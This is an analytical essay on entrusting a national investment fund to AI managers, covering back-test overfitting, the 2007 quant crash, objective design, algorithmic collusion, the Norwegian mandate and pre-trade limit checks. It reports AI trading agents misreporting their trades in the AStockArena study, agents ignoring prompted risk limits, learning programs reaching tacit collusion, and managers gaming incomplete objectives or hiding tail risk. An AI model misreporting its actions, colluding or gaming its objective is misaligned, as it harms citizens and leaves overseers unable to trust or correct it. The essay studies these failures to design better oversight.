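Back-tests, in which a researcher tries a strategy on past data, are prone to overfitting. Suppose she tries 1,000 independent strategies on ten years of prices, and each has an expected active return (its return minus its benchmark's) of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year. Over ten years, luck typically moves a strategy's average by 10/√10, or about 3.2 points a year. The luckiest of the 1,000 will usually average about 3.2 times that, so it will seem to have beaten its benchmark by 10 points a year for a decade. Someone who saw only this strategy would put the odds of such luck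 at less than 1 in 1,000, yet its expected active return next year is still zero.

AI makes this error easier to make, because a system like AlphaGPT can produce ideas much faster than a human team. Among a million worthless strategies, the best would appear to win by about 15 points a year. Researchers can correct for this by counting their failed attempts. A researcher who has tried 1,000 strategies and wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving any worthless strategy should require a lead of about 12 points a year, and then test the winner on data she has not used.

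Testing language models on past markets poses a further difficulty, since their training data may include information about the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It was right 75 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53 percent of the time. In this case the memory did not help it trade, as its forecasts were no better with the companies' real names than without them. Another model or prompt might make more use of what the model remembers. *Look-Ahead-Bench (2026)* tests for this problem, but so far only on five large American technology companies.

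A back-test can also use future information by mistake if it ignores the time of day that news came out, since companies often publish their results after the stock market closes. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock on good company news and sells it short on bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule traded at closing prices set before some of the headlines were published, and it earned 0.32 percent per trade. With the correct times, it lost 0.07 percent per trade.

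Live trading avoids both leaks, but the trials are short. The five models in *LiveMACE (2026)*, for example, traded for about 30 days. AI companies replace their models every few months, so hardly anyone will still be using a model by the time its live record is long enough to be informative.

### August 2007

A strategy can pass every sound test and still fail when too many funds adopt it. By 2007 funds had invested a great deal of money in market-neutral strategies like the one that buys the previous day's worst-performing stocks. Competition had reduced the profits from these strategies, so many funds borrowed more to maintain the returns investors expected. They also held many of the same positions because they had built their programs in similar ways from similar data.

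The trouble probably began in the American mortgage market, where investors' losses were mounting that summer. Khandani and Lo think that a large firm needed to raise cash or cut its risk, so it hurriedly closed a market-neutral portfolio, selling the shares it owned and buying back those it had sold short. These trades pushed down the prices of stocks that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of stocks they had shorted, so those funds lost money on both.

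Suppose one of these funds has 1 billion of investors' money, owns 4 billion of shares and has sold another 4 billion short, so its positions add up to eight times its capital. If the shares it owns fall by 2 percent and the ones it shorted rise by 2 percent, it loses 160 million, or 16 percent of its capital, even though the market as a whole may hardly have moved. It still has 8 billion of positions but only 840 million of capital, so it must close 1.28 billion of positions to get back to eight times its capital. It does this by selling shares that have fallen and buying back ones that have risen, which moves prices further in the same direction, and the next fund reaches its own limit.

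*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a follow-up using records of individual trades, dated a first burst of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. A longer one began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until 1 p.m. Losses spread on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the stock market as a whole moved little. From Wednesday, some of the traders who normally buy when others need to sell stopped doing so. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3 percent, and most of the market-neutral funds lost money again. Prices recovered much of their losses on Friday, but funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound.

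By then, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost between 5 and 30 percent for the month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If the bank's risk estimates had been right, even one such day should never have happened. A model that estimates risk from past prices can account for the effects of forced selling only if forced selling affected those prices. Khandani and Lo's simple strategy had shown no sign of stress when they simulated it through the financial crisis of August 1998.

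The paper infers all this from simulations and public data, without access to the funds' own books, so the firm that sold first remains unnamed. But its account fits the speed of the losses and the rebound better than the idea that the strategies had stopped working. In August 2007 the programs seem to have done what their owners wanted, unlike in an ordinary software failure such as Knight Capital's in 2012, when a faulty program sent out orders that nobody intended. Each fund's decision to cut its positions was sensible on its own, but together the decisions caused much of the loss.

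Language-model agents can crowd into the same trades even faster. In Barton's first group, where every account ran the same model, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same cryptocurrency within one hour on 1 March 2026. Over three weeks there were 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes.

### What carries over to a national fund

A repeat of August 2007 inside a national fund would look different, because a fund that has not borrowed cannot face a lender's demand for cash. Crowding could still hurt it. Suppose the invented fund divides its 10 trillion equally among ten AI managers that all run the same model, and bad news leads each to sell a tenth of its shares. Together they would offer 1 trillion of shares to private owners who hold only 2.5 trillion. Prices would collapse long before the sale was complete. Each manager might have tested its plan and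 found it safe because the test assumed that the others would do nothing.

The trials of language-model agents could not have revealed a problem of this kind. The accounts were tiny, and LiveTradeBench assumes that an agent's trades have no effect on prices. Wang included a charge for moving the price but let no order exceed 1 percent of a stock's average daily trading volume. Even a good record in these trials would be a weak argument for hiring an AI manager, because a national fund has little to gain from trading at home.

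Following instructions is a more relevant skill, and the evidence for it is better, though mixed. When Wang told agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 percent in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share they held in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, and it fell in all six comparisons. Barton and colleagues found written instructions less effective. Some of their prompts asked agents to work out how far a price could move before the exchange closed their position. The agents that did the calculation took bets just as large as the others, and the exchange closed their positions more often, in 5.8 percent of cases against 1.2 percent. The company concluded that limits have to be built into the software that places the orders, where the model cannot override them. This is easy to do for a limit on position size, but not for an instruction such as "do not back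 a merger that only raises prices".

An overseer would also need accurate reports of what the manager did, and in one study AI agents often failed to provide them. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,070 points at which 13 models had traded Chinese shares. At 73 percent of these points, the agent had misreported the trade, lacked evidence for it, or contradicted the state of its own trading account. The best model had at least one of these problems at 52 percent of its trades.

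None of these studies tested an AI system on dividing capital between factories, choosing a director or closing a company. Those decisions would also take longer to evaluate. Wang could score each of 9,101 purchases and sales within five trading days. If the invented fund gave 200 investment projects to an AI manager and another 200 to a human committee, it might wait ten years to learn which had chosen better, and the result would apply to a model that the fund had probably stopped using nine years earlier.

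## Writing the objective for a manager that owns the whole economy

A legislature must decide what it wants from the fund before it can say which of two managers chose better. Norway's objective, the highest return at an acceptable risk, suits a fund whose companies sell mostly to foreigners. If a German carmaker in the portfolio raises its prices, Norwegians share in the extra profit and pay almost none of the increase. When a fund owns most of its own country's companies, the citizens who receive the profits also buy the products, work in the factories, breathe the pollution and pay taxes to clean it up.

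### When the profit comes from the owners themselves

Suppose the makers of one product that citizens buy can sell Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, so selling more means charging less. Each unit costs 20 to make, including an ordinary return on the capital used. Profit here means anything beyond that return.

If several owners compete, the price falls to 20, customers buy 80 units, and profit is zero. Customers still benefit, because most of them would have paid more than 20. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers would have paid and what they did pay. It falls steadily from 80 for the keenest customer to zero for the last one, so the total is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

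A single owner of all the makers would choose the total output Q that maximises profit, which is (100 − Q − 20) × Q. The owner would make 40 units and sell them at a price of 60.

| | Competition | One profit-maximising owner |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 3,200 | 800 |
| Total benefit | 3,200 | 2,400 |

Customers lose 2,400 and the owner gains 1,600. The other 800 is lost because nobody now makes 40 units that customers valued at more than they cost. The fund's accounts would show only the higher profit. The invented fund would receive 1,280 of the 1,600 through its 80 percent stake. Even if it paid out all of this, citizens as a group would be 1,120 worse off than under competition. Those who never buy the product would come out ahead, at the expense of those who buy a lot of it.

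The fund would not need a secret price-fixing deal to use the joint monopoly power of the companies it owns. Hart and Zingales (2017) warn in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that managers who maximise the combined value of many companies may be able to use this power without any agreement, which would leave antitrust law unable to stop them.

Owning everything also gives the fund some reason to keep prices down. If its carmakers buy steel from its steelmakers, a higher steel price mostly moves profit from one of its companies to another. Vives and Azar, in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, modelled an economy of large firms with overlapping owners. With only one industry, more concentrated ownership generally lowered employment, real wages and workers' share of income. With several industries the effect could reverse, because an industry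 that expands helps firms in the others, and a common owner takes that into account. The size of this benefit is uncertain, and the fund could still hold down wages because it would own most employers.

Pollution causes a similar problem. In an example from Hart and Zingales, a company can earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or earn $100 and cause none. A manager told to maximise return picks the first, though it leaves society with $90 instead of $100. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to their shareholders. This works for charity, since shareholders can donate the money as well as the company can. It fails here unless shareholders can undo the pollution for less than the extra $50, and they may have no way to undo the pollution from something like an oil well.

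### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target. Profit is a fair measure of how useful a company is when rivals keep its prices near cost, because the company then has to cut costs or improve its product to earn more. Once one owner controls all the rivals, raising prices is an easier way to increase profit than cutting costs or improving products, so profit becomes a less reliable measure of usefulness.

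*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general result of this kind. In its model, people care about several features of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. People give a robot an objective that includes only some of these features, and the robot keeps improving its score on that objective.

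One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends videos or posts. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total benefit is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. If the system starts with 5 of each, total benefit is 20. If its objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, it will reduce the other two to zero and raise the two it counts to about 7.1 each. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total benefit falls from 20 to 14.1.

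According to the theorem, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push total benefit below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less and takes more resources to produce than the last. Second, at least one feature left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The result holds whatever method the robot uses and whichever features the objective includes.

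The theorem does not establish how fast the harm comes. In the monopoly example, the harm is limited because customers can stop buying and the owner has no reason to sell fewer than 40 units. But product safety or the climate could get much worse before anything stopped the decline. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the recommendation example, people gained at first and lost only later. A successful two-year trial of an AI manager would therefore be weak evidence that its objective was complete.

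Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective omits, so that any rise in its score is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The other is to revise the objective regularly. People look at the state of the world, work out which features they would now gain most from improving, and put those into the next objective. Each step then makes people better off, as long as the robot wastes nothing, does not obstruct the revisions and does not change the world faster than people can respond.

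A legislature could notice a sharp price rise within months and revise the objective the next year. If the manager cut research to raise profits, the damage might take ten years to appear, and by then the fund could have repeated the mistake in hundreds of companies. Revising the objective also assumes that people know what they value and can agree on it, which is often not true of parliaments.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people drafting a contract, who also cannot write down everything they intend. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, tested how such gaps affect investment decisions. They invented four clients, set up eight decisions, and had a program follow its instructions exactly. When they left the clients' liabilities out of the instructions,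 two of the eight choices broke the clients' requirements for available cash. When they passed on the wrong weights between client and adviser, four choices changed. The test shows that following instructions exactly does not protect against these errors, but it cannot show how common they are because the researchers planted them.

### Rival managers that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a country could restore competition by dividing the fund among several AI managers and telling each to maximise its own return. The paper simulates a market in which two trading programs are given the true value of an asset and other traders are not. A large order from either program pushes the price towards the true value, leaving less profit per share for both. The two would therefore earn the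 most together if both placed small orders, but either could earn more by placing a larger order while the other's stayed small.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table with a score for every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. The program usually places the order with the highest score, but sometimes it tries one at random, less often as time passes. After each trade, it adjusts that order's score slightly towards the result.

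Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and measured profits on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Average profits fell between 0 and 1 in every market they tried. Prices also became less informative, and the market became less liquid, meaning other people's orders moved prices more.

The programs reached this result in two ways. When others did little random trading, the programs learned to place small orders as long as the price moved moderately, and large ones after it moved sharply. This works like a punishment, since a program that places a large order to earn more moves the price and sets off a period of low profits for both. When random trading was heavy, a large order sometimes happened to coincide with a wave of similar orders from other people and lost a lot of money. The program then gave large orders a lower score and stopped trying them,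 so it never corrected for the bad luck. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement, and asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The distinction matters to a prosecutor, who needs evidence of an agreement, but customers pay the same price whether or not there was one.

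A better reason for caution is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading before their strategies stabilized. A manager that set factory prices once a month would never get that much practice, though it could train in a simulated market beforehand, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. The programs also traded an asset instead of running companies, but earlier simulations of retail pricing found collusion too.

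Collusion weakened as the number of traders grew, so ten managers would probably be better than two. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that using identical algorithms helps collusion but is not necessary for it. Hiring managers from different suppliers might therefore help, but each would still earn more when prices were high, and removing that incentive requires a different objective.

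### Five candidate objectives

| Objective | Who sets the weights | How later generations count | How a manager could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial return | Customers, in proportion to what they can spend | Through the return that markets require | Raise prices, hold down wages |
| Shareholder welfare | Citizens, by voting on company policy | As much as today's voters care about them | Choose the questions and their wording |
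| Weighted social welfare | The legislature | Through a discount rate set in law | Overstate benefits that are hard to measure |
| Return under hard constraints | The legislature, through the limits it picks | Through the return that markets require, plus any limits that protect them | Cut whatever the limits omit |
| An aim learned from citizens' choices | Whoever selects and combines the choices | Hardly at all, since they have made no choices yet | Influence what citizens choose |

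Hart and Zingales favour shareholder welfare, arguing that companies should do what their investors want, including on ethical questions, and that investors should vote on company policy. In their model, each voter gives harm to others a weight between 0 and 1. The clean option in the pollution example costs $50 of profit and avoids $60 of harm, so a voter supports it if her weight is above 50/60. The fund's citizens would suffer from the pollution themselves, unlike the voters in the model, so they should need less altruism to vote against it.

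Voting could settle a few broad policies but not thousands of prices, so the manager would have to estimate citizens' welfare for most decisions, and welfare would need a careful definition. Suppose the manager counts citizens only as customers and as owners of the fund's 80 percent. In the monopoly example, selling the product at cost would give citizens a benefit of 3,200, but giving it away would rank higher by this measure. Customers would take 100 units and gain 5,000, and the fund would bear 1,600 of the 2,000 loss, leaving citizens with 3,400. The private owners would bear the other 400, so the total benefit would fall from 3,200 to 3,000.

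A weighted social welfare function avoids this by counting everyone. The simplest version maximises consumer surplus plus w times profit. If w is 1, the manager charges 20, the competitive price. A legislature might reasonably choose a higher weight because the fund's profits replace taxes that discourage work. At a weight of 1.5, the manager would charge 40, twice the competitive price, and total benefit would fall by 200 before counting any gain from lower taxes. Small disagreements about weights can therefore have large effects on prices, and every industry would lobby over the weights.

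Publishing the weight given to each party's interests at least lets people see who pays. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, the objective openly weighed the adviser's interests against the client's. In six of eight decisions, this led to a more expensive level of service than the one best for the client. In each of those six, the client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the adviser gained between €3,062 and €10,381.

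Maximizing return under hard constraints requires less information. With a price cap of 25, the manager in the monopoly example would sell 75 units, earn 375, and reduce total benefit by only 12.5. But it could save 5 on every unit by using worse materials, which would double its profit until customers noticed. The legislature would have to add a minimum quality standard, and then further limits on whatever else the manager cut.

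An AI manager could also try to learn the aim from people's choices. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention systems that learn from comparisons between options, demonstrations and corrections. But people's choices depend on the situation. In Hart and Zingales's model, a shareholder who would vote for the clean company will also sell her shares to a bidder who plans to make it dirty, because her sale alone will almost certainly not decide the outcome. A system would infer from her sale that she does not care about pollution, and from her vote that she cares a lot. Learning from purchases has the further problem that rich people make more of them.

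### How much the future counts

The benefits of the fund's largest decisions arrive over decades, so any objective has to include a way to compare benefits now with benefits later. The usual method is to apply a discount rate r, so that an amount X received in t years is worth X/(1 + r)^t today. A gain of 1 trillion in 50 years counts as 608 billion at a rate of 1 percent, 228 billion at 3 percent and 87 billion at 5 percent. The choice of rate alone can determine whether the fund should build a railway or pay citizens more now.

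Economists often derive the discount rate from the formula r = δ + ηg, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is how much less people's welfare counts simply because they live later. Ramsey thought it indefensible to set δ above zero. Others accept a small positive value because humanity might not survive, or because most people care more about their own children than about distant descendants.

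With δ at 0, η at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. If automation raised growth to 10 percent, the discount rate would also be 10 percent, and a trillion in 50 years would count as only 8.5 billion today. That may be right if our descendants will be that much richer, but it would be a serious mistake if the growth forecast were wrong.

A manager with a purely financial aim would normally take its discount rate from the market. But the hypothetical fund supplies most of the country's capital, so how much it invests would largely determine the market rate, and the legislature would probably have to set the discount rate itself. A low rate gives more weight to later generations, but it also makes the objective easier to game, because the manager could justify almost any project with forecasts that nobody now in office will live to check. For a project that pays the same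 amount every year forever, payments more than 30 years away make up 74 percent of the value at a 1 percent rate, compared with 23 percent at a 5 percent rate.

### The case for a narrow financial aim

These difficulties are the best argument for giving the manager a purely financial objective. Auditors can check a profit figure, whereas Hart and Zingales themselves call shareholder welfare "a very slippery concept to define and measure". They also accept that managers might pursue their own interests under the guise of ethics. A minister who wants a factory in a marginal district will find it harder to get one if the manager can answer that it would lose money. The Sanders bill sets five unranked goals, and the minister could almost always find one that the factory served.

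The monopoly example shows the limits of both advantages. Any auditor would confirm the profit of 1,600, yet the decision behind it made the country poorer. The narrow aim also doesn't prevent every kind of political misuse. A finance minister who wanted more revenue without voting for a tax could get it by leaving the manager alone, and the fund would collect 1,280 while customers lost 2,400.

Friedman's followers would reply that the government should handle this through competition law and regulation, and let the fund concentrate on returns. In theory this works, because a price cap of 20 would restore the full 3,200. But the fund would lose its 1,280, so the same politicians would have to choose between lower prices and a larger payout to voters. Regulators would also need to set caps and quality standards for thousands of products, which is much of the work that a narrow objective was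 supposed to avoid.

The narrow aim does much better where the fund faces outside competitors. If foreign companies sell the same product for 25, the fund cannot charge more, and the loss in total benefit is at most 12.5. A legislature could reasonably ask for the highest return on the fund's foreign assets and in industries open to imports, and use a broader objective elsewhere. The hard cases would be electricity, housing and local services, which face little competition from imports and take up a large part of most households' income.

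## Mandates, benchmarks and risk limits as instructions from the legislature

Besides its objective, a manager needs to know how much of the citizens' money it may risk and on what kinds of asset. A legislature can decide both without choosing individual companies. Norway sets these terms in a regulation of about twenty pages, the Ministry of Finance's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), whose current text includes changes from November 2025.

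### The numbers in the Norwegian mandate

The benchmark of 70 percent equities and 30 percent bonds has affected the fund's value far more than anything the manager has done. In its 2026 *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund*, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance attributes about 97 percent of that value to money the state paid in and the return on the benchmark. The ministry says the fund would be 400 to 600 billion kroner smaller without active management.

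The ministry also uses the equity benchmark to steer money between regions, without having to judge individual companies. The benchmark starts from a global index of listed companies and multiplies the market value of each country's companies by a fixed factor. The factor is 2.5 for developed European countries, 1 for the United States and Canada, and 1.5 for everywhere else. Suppose North American companies are worth 60 trillion and developed European ones 15 trillion. The benchmark counts them as 60 trillion and 37.5 trillion, so Europe's share of the combined value rises from 20 to 38 percent.

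When share prices move, the mix drifts away from 70/30. The mandate requires rebalancing if the equity share of the benchmark is more than 2 percentage points away from 70 percent on the last trading day of a month. Suppose the fund is worth 20 trillion kroner, with 14 trillion in equities and 6 trillion in bonds, and equities fall by 20 percent. It now has 11.2 trillion in equities out of 17.2 trillion, or 65 percent. To get back to 70 percent, it must sell 840 billion kroner of bonds and buy equities when most people are reluctant to do so. The language-model agents in Wang's trials did the opposite in the crash of 2020, so a fixed rule may be more useful under an AI manager than under the present staff.

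Other limits apply directly to the portfolio. Equities must stay between 60 and 80 percent of the fund. Unlisted property may make up at most 7 percent, or 1.4 trillion kroner of a 20 trillion fund, and unlisted renewable-energy infrastructure at most 2 percent, or 400 billion. The fund may not own more than 10 percent of the voting shares in any company, with exceptions for property and renewable energy, and it may not invest in Norway at all. The invented fund, which owns 80 percent of its country's business capital, could not adopt either of the last two rules.

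### Tracking error

The mandate also limits how far the fund's return may stray from the benchmark's. The usual measure is tracking error, the standard deviation of active return. If a_t is the active return in year t, ā is the average over n years, and Σ means adding up over the years, then

tracking error = √[ Σ(a_t − ā)² / (n − 1) ].

For example, active returns of +0.5, −0.7, +0.8 and −0.2 percentage points average 0.1 and give a tracking error of 0.68 points.

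That calculation covers the past, while the mandate's limit applies to a forecast. Software compares the fund's present holdings with the benchmark's and estimates how far their returns could diverge, using data on how each asset's price varies and moves with the others. Suppose the fund differs from the benchmark only by holding 5 percentage points less in equities and 5 more in bonds, and the gap between equity and bond returns has a standard deviation of 15 points a year. The expected tracking error is 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points.

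The Norwegian Ministry of Finance tells the bank to aim for a standard deviation of no more than 1.25 percentage points in the fund's active returns, meaning its returns relative to the benchmark. The ministry must approve the method of calculation. The fund was worth about 22 trillion kroner at the end of September, according to Observer. If we round that down to 20 trillion, one standard deviation at the 1.25-point ceiling is 250 billion kroner. If active returns average zero and follow a bell curve, the fund would trail its benchmark by more than 250 billion kroner in about one year in six, and by more than 500 billion in about one year in 44.

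The limit applies only to losses from departing from the benchmark. Norges Bank's letter to the ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), reports a 2025 stress test in which AI fails to deliver the productivity gains that markets expect and the fund loses 35 percent of its value, or 7 trillion of its 20 trillion kroner. A fund that copied the benchmark exactly would lose about as much, even though its tracking error would be zero.

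An earlier mandate set a tighter limit of 1 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *Norway revises PF management mandate*. In recent years the managers seem to have left part of their limit unused. *Norway's SWF resembles index fund* reported in 2022 that specialists reviewing the fund's active management thought it looked like an index fund and used too little of its limit. The ministry decided in 2026 to leave the limits unchanged, European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* reports, and Norges Bank Investment Management expects its average use of risk to stay about the same. Norway therefore has little recent experience of a manager that uses the full 1.25 points year after year. An AI manager told to maximise return within its limits might use all of it from the first day, so a legislature should choose a limit it would accept if the manager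 did.

### Reference portfolios

New Zealand's sovereign fund gives its managers more freedom. Its board chooses a reference portfolio, a low-cost mix of listed assets that could meet the fund's goals without active management. This mix has long been about 80 percent shares and 20 percent bonds. Staff may buy other assets, such as forests or private companies, but they must pay for each purchase by selling a mix of shares and bonds with about the same market risk. Canada's national pension fund has used a similar method.

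Suppose the staff judge a toll road to be as risky as a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. If shares return 8 percent and bonds 3 percent, the mix would have earned 6 percent, so a road that returns 7 percent has added 1 percentage point. Comparing each asset with a mix of equal risk suits a national capital fund better than a list of permitted assets, because much of what the fund owns at home would not be in any index.

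However, the result depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the staff had judged the road to be as safe as a mix of 20 percent shares and 80 percent bonds, that mix would have earned only 4 percent, and the road would appear to have added 3 percentage points. An AI manager should not choose the mix against which its own purchases are measured. In New Zealand the fund's own board also picks the reference portfolio, while in Norway the ministry makes that choice. Giving an AI system the New Zealand board's powers would let it set the overall level of risk.

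### The 2026 dispute over caps

The fund follows the market, so the rise of technology shares has left a quarter of its equity portfolio in its ten largest holdings. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, told a German newspaper that the top ten might once have included an oil company, a bank and a retailer, but are now essentially all technology companies exposed to the same risks (Dagens PS's *Världens största fond spår hårdare tider efter rekordvinst* (2026)).

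In January 2026 an expert council on the fund said concentration should be a priority in the fund's risk management. The ministry then asked the bank for an analysis, as IPE's *Norway tells SWF to put big-tech concentration risk under microscope* reported. The bank replied in September, advising against caps on single companies, sectors or markets.

Norges Bank argues that market weights reflect investors' combined judgment of companies' prospects, and that a cap could cost the fund some of the return on the best performers. It adds that caps would not limit the risks they are meant to limit. Companies in many sectors now depend on hopes for AI, so a technology cap would cover only some of them. If a capped company split in two, each half might fall below the cap even though the fund's exposure had not changed.

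The point about missing the target is persuasive, but the evidence on lost returns is thin. In the letter's appendix, Norges Bank models caps on a global share index from 1994 to 2026. The index returned 8.80 percent a year without a cap, 8.67 percent with a very strict cap of 0.25 percent per company, and 8.82 percent with a cap of 3 percent. After 32 years, the strict cap would have left an investor about 4 percent poorer, and the loose one slightly richer. The caps did not make returns noticeably steadier. The 3 percent cap almost never took effect, so its result is weak evidence about a market as concentrated as today's.

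Supporters of caps can find a better argument in the same appendix, which compares how US shares performed relative to safe assets in the ten years after periods of high and low concentration. Over the last 50 years, shares beat safe assets by almost the same average margin in both cases, 7.4 percentage points a year after high concentration and 7.6 after low. In the worst decade that began with high concentration, shares trailed safe assets by 5.5 points a year, while in the worst that began with low concentration they beat them by 2.6 points. However, the ten-year periods overlap, so this gap may come mostly from the dotcom crash, and in data going back to 1926 the worst decades were about equally bad. Otaviano Canuto, a former executive director of the International Monetary Fund, told Observer that the fund is "diversified across the market, not away from it", so a fall in technology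 shares would hurt it badly. Its size would also prevent it from selling quickly once a fall began.

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg told reporters that people had urged Norway to leave the American market after the financial crisis, and that following their advice would have cost hundreds, perhaps thousands, of billions of kroner (Head Topics' *Stoltenberg advarer om risiko i oljefondets USA-investeringer*). That is true in hindsight, but the fund may still have invested too much there.

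The dispute also shows that a manager judged against a benchmark has little reason to avoid a risk that is also in the benchmark. The bank says it should not use its tracking-error limit to reduce concentration, because this has no clear link to higher returns and would make its active management hard to evaluate. The same is true of an AI manager, so only whoever sets the benchmark can deal with the risk. One option the letter does not discuss is to limit the fund's estimated loss in a named scenario, such as the disappointment over AI. This limit would count exposure in every sector, but somebody would have to write a realistic scenario and keep it up to date.

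### Taking large risks within the limits

A volatility limit works poorly against strategies that earn a little in most years and occasionally lose a great deal. Selling options can produce this pattern. Suppose the Norwegian fund sells options that act as insurance against a crash. Buyers pay the fund 0.15 percent of its value each year, or 30 billion kroner. In a crash, which happens in one year out of 50 on average, the fund pays them 8 percent of its value, or 1.6 trillion kroner.

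The expected gain is 0.15 − 0.02 × 8 = −0.01 percent a year, so the strategy loses money on average. But the chance of ten years without a crash is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, and during those years the fund would report the same small gain over its benchmark every year. Even when calculated from the true odds, the standard deviation is 8 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 1.12 percentage points, which is within the limit of 1.25.

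The ministry requires the bank's Executive Board to set further limits for risks that volatility tends to miss. In Norges Bank's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, the board limits expected shortfall to 3.75 percent a year. Expected shortfall is the average loss relative to the benchmark in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. For the option strategy, 2 of those 2.5 percentage points are crash years, in which it loses 7.85 percent after counting the buyers' payments. The other half point is ordinary years, in which it gains 0.15 percent. Its expected shortfall is therefore (2 × 7.85 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 2.5 = 6.25 percent, which exceeds the limit. Folketrygdfondet, which manages Norway's much smaller domestic fund, adopted the same kind of limit in 2017, at 9 percentage points.

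Expected shortfall is only as reliable as the estimated chance of a crash. If the bank's model put that chance at one year in 200, expected shortfall would be 1.45 percent and the strategy would pass. The board also caps the face value of the options the fund sells at 2.5 percent of the fund, a cruder limit that needs no forecast. A put option obliges its seller to buy shares at an agreed price, so the seller cannot lose more than that price, and under this cap the fund could never owe 8 percent on its puts.

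But a manager can get the same pattern of returns in other ways, such as lending to weak companies, which pay extra interest until they default. Assets without a daily market price can also hide risk. The mandate requires an outside valuation of unlisted property at least once a year, and a building valued once a year appears less volatile than shares in the same building would on an exchange. An AI manager that searched thousands of assets for the highest return within its limits would tend to take risks that the limits do not measure, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

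Relative limits have a further weakness in the invented fund's home market, because a benchmark of all the country's companies would consist mostly of the fund's holdings. Suppose the fund owns 80 percent of every company, and its manager pushes them all into a project that fails and destroys 1 percent of their value. The fund loses 100 billion, but the benchmark also falls by 1 percent, so the active return is zero and the project adds nothing to tracking error.

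Norges Bank's board also requires the equity portfolio to overlap with its benchmark by at least 60 percent. This rule could never restrain the invented fund, because the fund's own holdings make up 80 percent of its benchmark and the overlap would be at least 80 percent whatever it held. If the benchmark left out the fund's shares, the fund's choice of companies would affect the comparison again. But private owners would still share the losses from a bad project, so the comparison would still not show those losses. For domestic investments, the legislature would need absolute limits, such as an amount of money or a number of jobs.

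### Limits that software can check before a trade

A fund can enforce an absolute limit before an order is carried out. The AI manager would send each proposed order to a separate program that it cannot alter. The program would calculate what the fund would own after the order, compare that with every limit, and then pass the order, block it or send it to a person. Barton and colleagues recommended this kind of control for trading agents.

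Many of Norges Bank's existing rules would fit into such a program. For instance, borrowing may not exceed 5 percent of the equity and bond portfolios, and no outside firm may manage more than 0.5 percent of the fund. Other rules would fit only in part, such as the requirement that the Executive Board approve any property investment that is above $2.5 billion or "of an unusual nature or major importance". Software can check the amount, but applying the second criterion takes judgment.

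Norway has a good way to turn some of this judgment into a check. The Executive Board must approve every type of financial instrument and every market before the fund uses it, and can do so only if the bank can control the risks involved. People have to assess those risks, but a program can then reject anything not on the approved list.

For the invented fund, a legislature could start with four limits.

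| Limit | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration: no company gets more than 10 percent of the year's new capital | Amounts paid to each company and its subsidiaries | Whether separate companies depend on the same risk |
| Turnover: the manager sells no more than 2 billion of shares a day | The day's total sales | When an emergency justifies an exception |
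| Size: a committee approves any investment above 1 billion | The amount, added to earlier investments in the same company | Whether several small projects are really one large one |
| Reserved decisions: people approve mergers, large closures and changes to the AI system | Legal filings, job numbers, software versions | Whether an unusual case belongs on the list |

The turnover limit mainly gives overseers time to intervene. At 2 billion a day, the manager would need 500 trading days to sell a tenth of the fund, so overseers could notice and stop the sale long before it finished. But the limit could also block useful trades, including those that a rebalancing rule requires, so the legislature would have to exempt trades that follow from a fixed rule.

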